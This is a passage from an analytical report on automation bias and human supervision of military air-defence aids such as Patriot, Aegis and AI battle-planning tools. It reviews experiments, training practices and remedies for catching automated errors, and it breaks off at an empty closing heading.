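Accident inquiries rarely record the mistakes that operators catch. Experimenters can count them, because they decide when an automated aid fails and know the right answer every time. But most participants are students or volunteers, the sessions are short, and a wrong choice doesn't kill anyone.

The experiments measure two opposite tendencies, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the aid gave no alert. Errors of commission are the main danger in semi-automatic mode, and errors of omission are the main danger in automatic mode. People show algorithm aversion when they reject an automated output that is more reliable than their own judgement.

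### Loss of vigilance

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed more targets late in a watch. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double-length jump. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that. The task involved no automation, but like a quiet night at a missile battery, it consisted mostly of waiting for a rare signal.

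Operators often have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people without pilot training steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between about 88% and 56%. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught most failures however reliable the system was. Competing tasks therefore seem to be a large part of why people miss failures. Both the captain of the Vincennes, who was fighting gunboats, and the crew of the Gettysburg, who were landing a helicopter, had such tasks.

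People can also miss a failure when the correct information is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Half also had an automated aid that was usually right and signaled when they needed to act. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Trained crews might do better, because students have no professional habit of cross-checking instruments. However, the adviser on the Vincennes also failed to check a correct display.

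*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially if society still holds them responsible for the outcome. It draws on work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), whose participants noticed few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The researchers then had some of them do the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and this group went on to catch significantly more failures than those who had only monitored. A battery's operators could similarly classify recorded or simulated tracks by hand during quiet periods, provided that nobody could mistake those tracks for real ones.

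### Slow return to control

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what is happening. Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked people to make navigation decisions with an expert system's help, then made the system fail. These participants took longer to decide on their own than people who had worked manually throughout. Those who had used full automation had the most trouble and understood the situation least well. Those who had kept some part in the decisions recovered better.

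Research on self-driving cars shows more clearly how much people vary in the time they need to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and those who had been reading took between about 3 and 28. The typical driver needed 5 or 6 seconds, but a designer who allowed only that long would leave the slowest drivers unprepared.

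These times do not transfer directly to air defence. A driver can see the road, while a missile operator must reconstruct the air picture from symbols, and drivers who know there is no emergency have no reason to hurry. But the variation in times between people matters for the earlier examples. The supersonic missile left a person 12 seconds, in which an average operator might take over while a slow one might not yet have begun to assess the track.

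### Wrong advice does more harm than wrong information

A targeting aid can display information about an aircraft or recommend what to do about it. Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared the two in a simulated air-defence task in which participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants received only the aircraft's status, some only a recommendation, and some both. All three versions helped when the aid was reliable, but when it was unreliable, performance suffered more among participants who relied on recommendations than among those who had only the status information.

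A likely explanation is that people given status information still have to decide what to do. Someone who reads "engage" can fire without asking whether to, whereas someone who reads "hostile" still has to ask, and may notice that the aircraft is climbing out of a civil airport.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation in which 18 participants matched enemy targets with the friendly units best placed to attack them. One version of the aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended pairings in different ways. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Reliable advice made decisions faster. When the aid was 80% reliable, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60%, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. The difference between the two was larger with the more reliable aid, perhaps because participants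 had stopped checking its recommendations.

Unreliable aids can also impair professionals' performance. In an experiment on air traffic controllers, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that reliable automation helped controllers detect conflicts between aircraft sooner and more accurately than they did manually. With imperfect automation, their performance dropped significantly. They also felt more confident of managing without the aid after using the imperfect version, so they had recognised that it was poor but had not fully compensated for its errors. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do slightly more harm than one that raised false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

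Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied such findings to time-critical military decisions in a 2004 paper on automation bias. She warned that when a computer presents a single solution, people under pressure may stop looking for evidence against it. In one experiment she drew on, by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), airline pilots and dispatchers planned routes around bad weather. They were more likely to accept a poor route from the computer when it proposed one at the outset than when they had to sketch their own first.

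Recommendations may be worth keeping despite their occasional errors when a battery's crew has only seconds to act. Status information gives a crew with more time a better chance of catching a mistake.

### Identification aids for soldiers

Infantry experiments more closely resemble a decision to fire. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), 12 US military police soldiers shot live ammunition at pop-up targets. Each scenario had ten enemy and five friendly targets, which differed only in camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and their rifles carried a simulated identification aid that was right 100% or 60% of the time.

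The aid's reliability and poor visibility both strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the two factors interacted. A common measure of effect size, calculated from Kogler's test statistics, is about 0.78 for the aid's reliability and 0.43 for visibility, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither factor significantly changed how many enemies the soldiers missed, and using the aid did not slow them down enough to matter in practice. The experiment had only 12 participants, and the targets did not shoot back.

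Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared two aids in a computer simulation of infantry combat. One was an IFF device on the rifle that showed a blue light for a friend and stayed dark for anything else. The other was a hand-held map of friendly positions. Both aids significantly reduced the rate at which the 24 participants shot friends, and neither was better than the other. But the map made participants more willing to fire, perhaps because an empty spot on it looked like proof that no friend was there. Those with the IFF device or no aid tended to hold back.

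In a second experiment, also with 24 participants, Bryant and Smith delayed the map by 10 seconds. Participants hit about as many enemies as before but shot significantly more friends. Warning them about the delay did not solve the problem, and they remained strongly inclined to fire. The warned trials seem to have come after the unwarned ones, so participants may already have noticed the delay, which would hide some of the benefit of a warning.

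Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had more success with disclosure. Their simulated aid recognised friends with a working transponder and labelled everything else "unknown", much as a missing IFF reply leaves a target unidentified. They varied the percentage of "unknown" targets that were enemies, and told half of their 24 participants that percentage. Those participants adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others.

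The warning about "unknown" targets was more useful than the warning about late data. A participant who knows that one in three "unknown" targets is a friend can demand more evidence before firing, but knowing that a map is 10 seconds old does not show where a friend has gone. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the friend could be anywhere within 15 metres of the marked position. Drawing a circle of that radius on the map would be more useful than warning the user that the data are late.

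### A survey of 9,000 adults

Small experiments cannot show much about how people differ. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore ran an aircraft identification task with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples were representative, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

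Each person practised on five aircraft with feedback and then classified ten more as friendly or enemy. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft, which was partly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

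People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

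People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those with a perfect score switched 18% of the time. How the AI was described also affected the perfect scorers more. They switched about 20% of the time for the well-tested AI and 16% for the one still in testing. The description made less difference to people who had little trust in AI generally.

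This is good evidence that people use the same advice differently, but weaker evidence about bias, because the main analysis counts every switch, including switches away from a wrong first answer. A further analysis gives some support to the idea that knowledge helps. Among people who had done poorly during practice, accuracy in using the advice was higher for those with more AI background, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. But three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on the AI background index, which ran as high as 0.86, so the downward part of the curve is based on a minority.

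The effects were also small. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and harder images raised it by 3.5. The regression for AI advice, which included several such factors, explained only about 1.5% of the variation in switching. A commander could not use a questionnaire about AI to predict which operator would follow a bad recommendation.

### West Point cadets and the public

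For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured bias and aversion using only the easier rounds, because participants in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

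| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

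The third row is the most useful for comparing bias because it covers only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes, age and sex. In the underlying estimate, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than those of a member of the public, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% lower.

Cadets also took more account of how well tested the adviser was, for both AI and human advisers. They were less convinced than the public that AI is more accurate than people, yet more likely to see benefits in it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust, meaning their trust matched what they knew about the aid. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

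Several other differences could have contributed. The cadets took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. They were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Just under half of the 529 invited cadets took part, for a small course bonus. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was 52% with two possible answers, which is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The statistical adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

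The aid's advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions by design, so it was no better than chance, even when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. A skilled participant would have done best to ignore it and look at the aircraft. Cadets who switched more often for the adviser described as well tested were responding sensibly to that description, but it did not match the aid's performance.

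The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they analysed 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total expected without that restriction. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, which would give about 519 trials. The figure for the public fits the same pattern. This suggests that the aversion figures of 44% and 45% include people who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed, which is not aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The study is therefore much better evidence about commission errors than about aversion.

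Even the result on commission errors does not establish how crews behave in combat. The 7- or 10-second limit put the cadets under some pressure during the first identification, but they had no other tasks, no superior waiting for an answer and no missile coming towards them. They had not spent six hours watching an empty screen. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while a Patriot operator sees the system's label as soon as the track appears.

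The survey could not test omission errors, the kind that matters most in automatic mode, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets' result is encouraging for an officer who reviews proposed targets one at a time, but much less informative about a crew that has to interrupt a machine.

### When an aid is almost always right

An operator who sees an aid give 500 correct answers has little reason to check the next one. Checking takes effort and almost never finds an error, so people learn to do less of it and may not be checking when an error occurs. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system in much the same way.

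Several experiments support this account. A systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid "that was constantly highly accurate" than with one whose accuracy varied. The engine-gauge experiment is an example. But such comparisons do not show whether high accuracy or steady performance is the cause, because an aid of varying accuracy both makes more errors and gives people more reminders that it can fail.

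Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when it failed. These drawbacks were greatest once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, which fits the findings of Crocoll and Coury. The analysis compared how much the automation did but not how often it was right, so it supports only part of the argument.

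Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of medical decision aids and pooled the suitable ones to measure the direct effect of wrong advice. When an aid's advice was wrong, its users were about 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without the aid. This is a real increase in errors, but users were far from following the aid blindly.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and found that people performed better overall as the aids became more reliable. Aids that were less than about 70% reliable were, on average, worse than no aid. Making an aid less reliable to keep operators alert would therefore be a mistake.

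A calculation shows how both findings can be true. If an aid is right 80% of the time and the operator catches three-quarters of its errors, 50 errors get through in 1,000 tracks. If a better aid is right 99% of the time and the operator catches only a fifth of its errors, 8 get through. The operator is a much poorer backup with the better aid, but the team makes far fewer mistakes. The danger is that a designer will assume the operator still catches three-quarters of the errors, and so expect two or three to get through instead of 8.

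The catch rates in this example are assumptions. Real rates are difficult to measure for very reliable aids, because each participant in a long experiment would see only one error from an aid that errs once in 1,000 cases. Most laboratory aids therefore fail far more often than an armed force would accept, so their users have more chances to learn not to trust them.

### AI-generated battle plans

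In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) with experienced battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Participants chose courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a threat, with and without AI tools.

The Air Force said that in the second experiment the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced about 30 times as many options as teams without it, and had an error rate on par with that of people. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force was more cautious that September. He said the AI had produced more plans in much less time, but not all were completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right type of sensor for the weather.

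The software appeared to perform much better in the third experiment. The Air Force reported that AI recommendations were up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that 97% of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid. People working without the software took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

This comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several programs against human teams in general. Its meaning also depends on how the judges defined a valid plan. A plan that wastes fuel and one that sends a missile towards a friendly aircraft could each count as one failure, although the second is far worse. Readers therefore need a list of the errors and their likely consequences as well as the error rate.

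Speed and volume also change the reviewer's job. If each plan has a 97% chance of being valid and errors are independent, a list of ten plans has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one. The battle manager must find it among nine sound plans that look much like it, which is hardest when the error is subtle. A better test of human backup would plant known errors in the lists and count how many battle managers catch in the time available.

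### Which remedies help

Showing the aid's confidence in each case can help people decide when to follow it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

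The experiment used trained pilots under time pressure, which makes it more relevant to air defence than most experiments on automated aids. But its result depends on well-calibrated confidence scores. If a classifier gives a wrong label a high confidence score, a crew that has learned to rely on the score will be more likely to accept the label.

Showing people the underlying data lets them check an automated aid's output. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave 27 pilots a display that either described an in-flight icing problem or told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, particularly if the display had told them what to do. An equivalent display for an air-defence crew would show altitude, speed, and the source and age of each identity report next to the system's identity label. This helps only if the fault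 that made the label wrong has not corrupted the other data too.

Explaining an automated aid's errors can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to find a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it performed better than they did. An explanation of why it might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti (2025) in favour of designs that make people verify the output independently, and caution that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

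The most direct way to make people think independently is to ask for their own judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. In the first design, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. In the second they had to request the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked these designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from them.

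In both of Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft surveys, every participant answered before receiving advice. Neither survey included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much answering first protected people from following wrong advice. If it did protect them, the 8% and 18% rates of following wrong advice would underestimate how often people follow it when a system displays its label immediately.

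Recording a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation takes time. An officer reviewing a proposed target over several hours can do it. An operator with 64 seconds might manage it for one track, but not for eight at once. Against the supersonic missile, making an independent judgement on each track would use up the time needed to act, so a confidence warning on the few doubtful tracks would be more practical.

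## Training air and ground crews to take over

A clear on-screen warning is of little use to a crew that has never practised acting on one. A takeover can involve operators, commanders, maintainers and aircrew, each with a different job to learn.

| Who | What they must be able to do when the automation fails | What they should practise |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Doubt a confident label, find evidence outside the system and veto one engagement without stopping the rest | Challenging a wrong track before the weapon fires |
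| Commanders | Know which mode each weapon is in, and choose between cancelling one engagement, "cease fire" and "hold fire" | Giving the right order within seconds, on incomplete reports |
| Maintainers | Find faults that built-in tests miss and tell the crew what no longer works | Testing IFF and data links with real aircraft, and briefing each new watch |
| Aircrew | Stay identifiable, and return safely when their equipment fails | Flying home without IFF and answering a challenge by radio |

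### Maintainers and aircrew

Nobody had told the sailors on watch aboard the Gettysburg about the IFF faults, so they could not allow for them. According to TWZ, people aboard had also not properly reported the faults up the chain of command. A useful fault report includes what the next watch should do differently. If the report is only "IFF intermittent," operators have to guess how to respond, so a better one would be "Mode 5 replies are dropping out, so call any silent aircraft before reporting it as hostile."

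Maintainers also need to test the whole path from the ship's interrogation signal to the reply on the screen, using an aircraft whose position they know. One successful test proves little if a fault comes and goes. If it loses one reply in five at random, a single test will pass 80% of the time, but ten tests will all pass only about 11% of the time.

Aircrew have to keep their transponders working. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* pointed out that a broken or accidentally switched-off transponder could be enough to cause a friendly-fire incident. A checklist can catch a wrong switch setting, but the Tornado's crew had no sign that their transponder had failed, so pilots also need somebody outside the aircraft to test it. The RAF wanted a check after take-off, which could be repeated on the way home, before the aircraft comes within range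 of friendly missiles.

Aircrews should practise returning without IFF in case an IFF check fails. They need to know which corridor, height and speed to fly, whom to call and where to wait if nobody answers. Missile crews should practise the same procedure from the ground. DOT&E has recommended testing Patriot in joint and allied exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. In such an exercise, a pilot could fly home with the transponder off while a battery without live missiles tries to identify the aircraft.

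### Safety pilots in an AI-flown jet

Some pilots now supervise automation from inside the cockpit. AI software can fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, while safety pilots aboard stand ready to switch off the software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The safety pilots never needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

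The test team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and then flew the two jets at each other, to within about 600 metres. This gave the safety pilots time to learn how the software normally flew before they had to judge it at close range.

The record is encouraging but short. Even if it covered all 21 flights, zero disengagements would be compatible with a true rate as high as 13% per flight. It also doesn't measure how well the pilots would have taken over, because they never had to. Their job was easier than a missile operator's in an important way, because a safety pilot can see the other aircraft and feel the jet move, while an operator at a console often has only the information the system itself provides.

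### Routine drills and adaptive expertise

The Army board that investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns criticised crew training for emphasising "rote drills" over "high-level judgment". In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) turned this criticism into a training plan for the Army's air-defence units. They distinguish routine expertise, the ability to perform reliably when things are as they seem, from adaptive expertise, the ability to recognise that something is unusual and work out what to do.

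The training plan is based on psychologist Gary Klein's model of how experts decide under time pressure. Experts notice cues, recognise a pattern, recall an action that suited it before, and quickly imagine how that action would turn out. They rarely list and score options. Imagining the outcome depends on a mental model, an understanding of how the system works and what could make it go wrong.

An operator with routine expertise might see a fast, descending track with no IFF reply, identify it as an anti-radiation missile and fire. An operator with adaptive expertise would recognise the same pattern but also know that a friendly jet returning with a failed transponder can look like this, and so would have a reason to check before firing.

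Adaptive training needs scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", as the Defense Science Board recommended. Hawley and Mares warn against just replaying the surprises of 2003, because the next war will bring different ones. They add that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because its members start to recognise it and play to win. An instructor has to give feedback straight away and explain why a decision was right or wrong. This combination of relevant practice and expert feedback is called deliberate practice.

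Drills are still useful. In the earlier example, a short-range ballistic missile leaves a person 18 seconds, which is too little time for open-ended problem solving. Hawley and Mares treat routine skill as the foundation for adaptive skill, though they consider crew drills unsuitable as the method for teaching air battles. One way to combine routine and adaptive skill is to make a check part of the drill. If crews always ask why the software chose a label before they act on it, they can do so quickly even when frightened.

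### Certified or qualified

Army crews are certified much sooner than Hawley and Mares think they can become experts. In the battalion programme they describe, a soldier must pass basic individual tasks within 90 days of arriving, join a certified crew within 180 days and complete the advanced level within 270 days. Each level ends with a harder simulated air battle. Soldiers and trainers told Hawley's team that the 180-day certificate, the entry standard for Patriot crews, was equivalent to a learner's permit.

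Israel required at least 31 months of training and unit experience before fully certifying a Patriot tactical control officer. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40 months. Hawley and Mares also cite a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

These comparisons show that other organisations consider long preparation necessary, but not how many mistakes it prevents. Norman's figure is too general to set a standard for a missile crew. A commander would do better to test whether crews can handle an unfamiliar fault than to count their hours. Still, the difference in time is large. A soldier who leaves a crew job after two years would have spent 15 months at the Army's advanced level but still be seven months short of the Israeli minimum.

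### What the Army changed after 2003

In *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (2008), Hawley describes a three-year effort to implement and evaluate some of his team's recommendations. By the time he wrote about it in *Armed Forces Journal* in 2011, the work had lasted five years.

The Army accepted that the system was not always right, added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch, and introduced the Weapon Safe control. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews to question how the system classifies and identifies a track.

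The first major check on the new approach was the post-war software test. Crews trained for it from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and completed the planned events, but they missed their training goals. Hawley blames low standards, unsuitable methods, poor feedback and too little attention to air battles, the unit's main task in the test. The organisers then rewrote some test events, which he says test planners often do to work around weak crews. This can make a test run smoothly while hiding how the crew would cope in a real battle.

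Hawley's team later worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration of deliberate practice. Expert instructors used separate training equipment and new lessons to train soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The team wanted to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and what soldiers would think of it. Hawley reports positive results on all three points, but he gives no scores and his team was evaluating its own idea.

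Afterwards, units were able to acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt deliberate practice, which Hawley considered the most important part. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army also had not substantially lengthened training or kept people in crew jobs long enough to become proficient. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) had already identified short training times, frequent job changes, poor training quality and weak motivation among trainees as obstacles.

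For more than a decade, independent testers found that Patriot training was inadequate. In its 2017 report, DOT&E judged that the training still did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had in tests of three earlier software versions. Patriot hit all five targets in that year's flight tests, so the hardware could work well even when training was poor. DOT&E also repeated a recommendation to launch targets unannounced within longer time windows. Crews that know roughly when a target is coming do not have to stay vigilant.

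Army procedures help explain why the problem lasted. When a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. But when the 2006 test revealed poor training, the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible for training, so they did not have to act on the findings. Requiring the same kind of plan for training faults would be a simple reform.

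### What Patriot soldiers consider most dangerous

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). The soldiers ranked eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0.

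Most soldiers said in interviews that the Army's warnings had made them unlikely to accept a firing recommendation without thinking. The retraining may have worked, or the soldiers may have been overconfident. It is impossible to tell from the interviews alone, because nobody measured what the soldiers did when the system was wrong. The most experienced soldiers thought operators could still rely on the system too much in less obvious ways. For example, an operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar may trust a track that the fault has distorted.

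Soldiers taught themselves much of what they knew about the system during deployments. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, and training crew members in each other's jobs before they deploy. They also want evaluators to score skills such as noticing changes and sharing information, because a crew can get the right result by luck. For example, an aircraft may survive an exercise because the crew was too slow to fire, rather than because they questioned its label.

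### What the Navy learned from the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the Navy set up a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress). According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded from more than ten years of research that good decisions depend above all on understanding the situation, which marginally skilled operators cannot do however good their displays are. It also concluded that Aegis crews need practice in making adaptive decisions, and that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals.

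In one experiment from this research, Entin and Serfaty (1999, *Adaptive Team Coordination*) taught teams to recognise rising stress and change how they worked together, such as by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved significantly and outperformed a control group in simulated air-defence work. The control group makes this better evidence than the Patriot demonstration.

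Hawley and Mares cite Army aviation research in which training aircrews to coordinate worked as well as keeping the same people together for long periods. This matters for units whose members change often.

None of these studies measured how many friendly aircraft a trained crew would save, but they taught skills relevant to both Navy shootdowns. On the Vincennes, nobody corrected the false altitude reports. On the Gettysburg, by Eyer's account, two people had the right identification and neither made sure the captain heard it. Crews can practise repeating a warning until someone acknowledges it, even if they don't know which equipment will fail next.

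### An exercise with a silent fault

A good exercise would give a crew a fault that the display does not show and measure what happens. For a silent IFF failure, it could run like this:

1. The instructor disconnects the simulator from all live weapons and confirms that the crew can handle ordinary scenarios.
2. The crew starts a long, mostly quiet watch. Friendly jets are due back, and a flight schedule, a radio and a neighbouring unit can all provide correct information about them.
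3. At a random time, the instructor stops the IFF set from sending questions. The screen still shows it as working, and the software begins to label a silent friendly jet as hostile with high confidence.
4. An observer records when the first clue appears, such as two jets that answered earlier falling silent together. The observer then times how long the crew takes to notice, to challenge the label and to decide.
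5. The instructor replays the event immediately and asks each person what they knew and whom they told.
6. In later sessions the instructor uses other faults. Some sessions have no fault at all, and the silent aircraft is a real attacker.

The outside information in the second step is essential because without it a crew could pass only by luck, and the exercise would teach people to guess. The sessions without a fault are just as important, since a crew could otherwise pass by vetoing everything.

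The instructor should compare the times with a deadline. If the crew has 64 seconds, as with the subsonic missile in the earlier example, a crew that notices the fault after 20 seconds, calls the jet at 28 and vetoes the shot at 45 has succeeded. A crew that notices at 50 and gets an answer from the pilot at 70 has understood the problem too late. The share of crews that acted correctly before the deadline is a better measure than the average time to notice the fault, which leaves out crews that never noticed it. If four crews out of ten notice after about 20 seconds and six never do, the average is still about 20 seconds.

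The score must also include wrong vetoes. In the earlier example with 990 hostile tracks, training that made crews more suspicious might save two more friendly aircraft, but if it also raised wrong vetoes from 5% to 6%, it would let about ten more attackers through.

The Army or Navy could evaluate the exercise by giving half its crews this training and the other half the same hours of ordinary drills, then testing both groups on a fault neither has seen. If the training raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, the test would need about 40 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single battalion could not supply that many, so several units would have to take part, using the same scenarios and scoring.

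### Why simulators fall short and skills fade

Instructors using a simulator can introduce only the faults they can imagine. The simulator may also not reproduce a flaw that causes failures in real operations, such as interference between radars or a bug that appears only when a ship's systems work together. Hawley considers training for extreme situations perhaps the most serious weakness of simulators, because those are the situations that need a skilled person. He reports that Patriot crews continued to make errors like those of 2003 in later tests, especially when events did not go as expected.

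People also behave differently when they know they are in an exercise. If a fault appears in one session out of three, crews will look for it, whereas on a real deployment they may go months without one. Drzymala and colleagues note that Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time in the field but rarely in training, which makes vigilance hard to teach before deployment. Inserting simulated faults into real watches would be more realistic, but a crew could mistake a real track for part of the exercise, so this is safe only on a duplicate console that cannot control weapons.

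Skills fade without practice, and automation removes many of the chances to practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of earlier experiments and found almost no skill loss immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. The loss was greater for mental tasks than for physical ones. This suggests that an operator's judgment about when to use a veto button may fade long before the ability to find it quickly.

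Refresher training should test crews' judgement, and their results can show how often they need retraining. If most crews catch an unfamiliar fault one month after training but only half do so after six months, an annual exercise is too infrequent.

### The Army and the Navy compared

In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a comparison of how the Army uses Patriot and the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can identify, track and engage targets automatically, and both let a person stop an engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services nevertheless developed different habits in using them.

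Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and crews learned from training and past success to trust the system. The Navy favoured human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of crew habits from those of system design. According to CSET, Aegis crews can switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks separately, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. Navy crews may therefore have kept more control partly because their equipment gave them more ways to do so.

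A month later the Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets. The shootdown supports Kahn and colleagues' warning that neither approach removes the risk of accidents, but it weakens their description of the Navy as biased towards human judgement. The captain made the decision, yet investigators found that people at several levels had relied too heavily on the ship's technology, which suggests that a service can require people to decide and still leave them dependent on a faulty system.

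The 1991 manual warned that IFF might be faulty and told crews to get other air units to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That instruction may protect a ship from a real missile, but it also makes crews treat a missing reply as a reason to fire, even though faulty equipment could have caused it. When jets are returning to a nearby carrier, a better rule would require a radio call first whenever time allows.

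According to TWZ, the Navy responded to the Gettysburg shootdown with 15 training initiatives led by its Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. It does not appear to have published a list of them or any results. To judge whether crews have improved, the public would need before-and-after scores on something like the silent-fault exercise.

### Whether training can make supervision reliable

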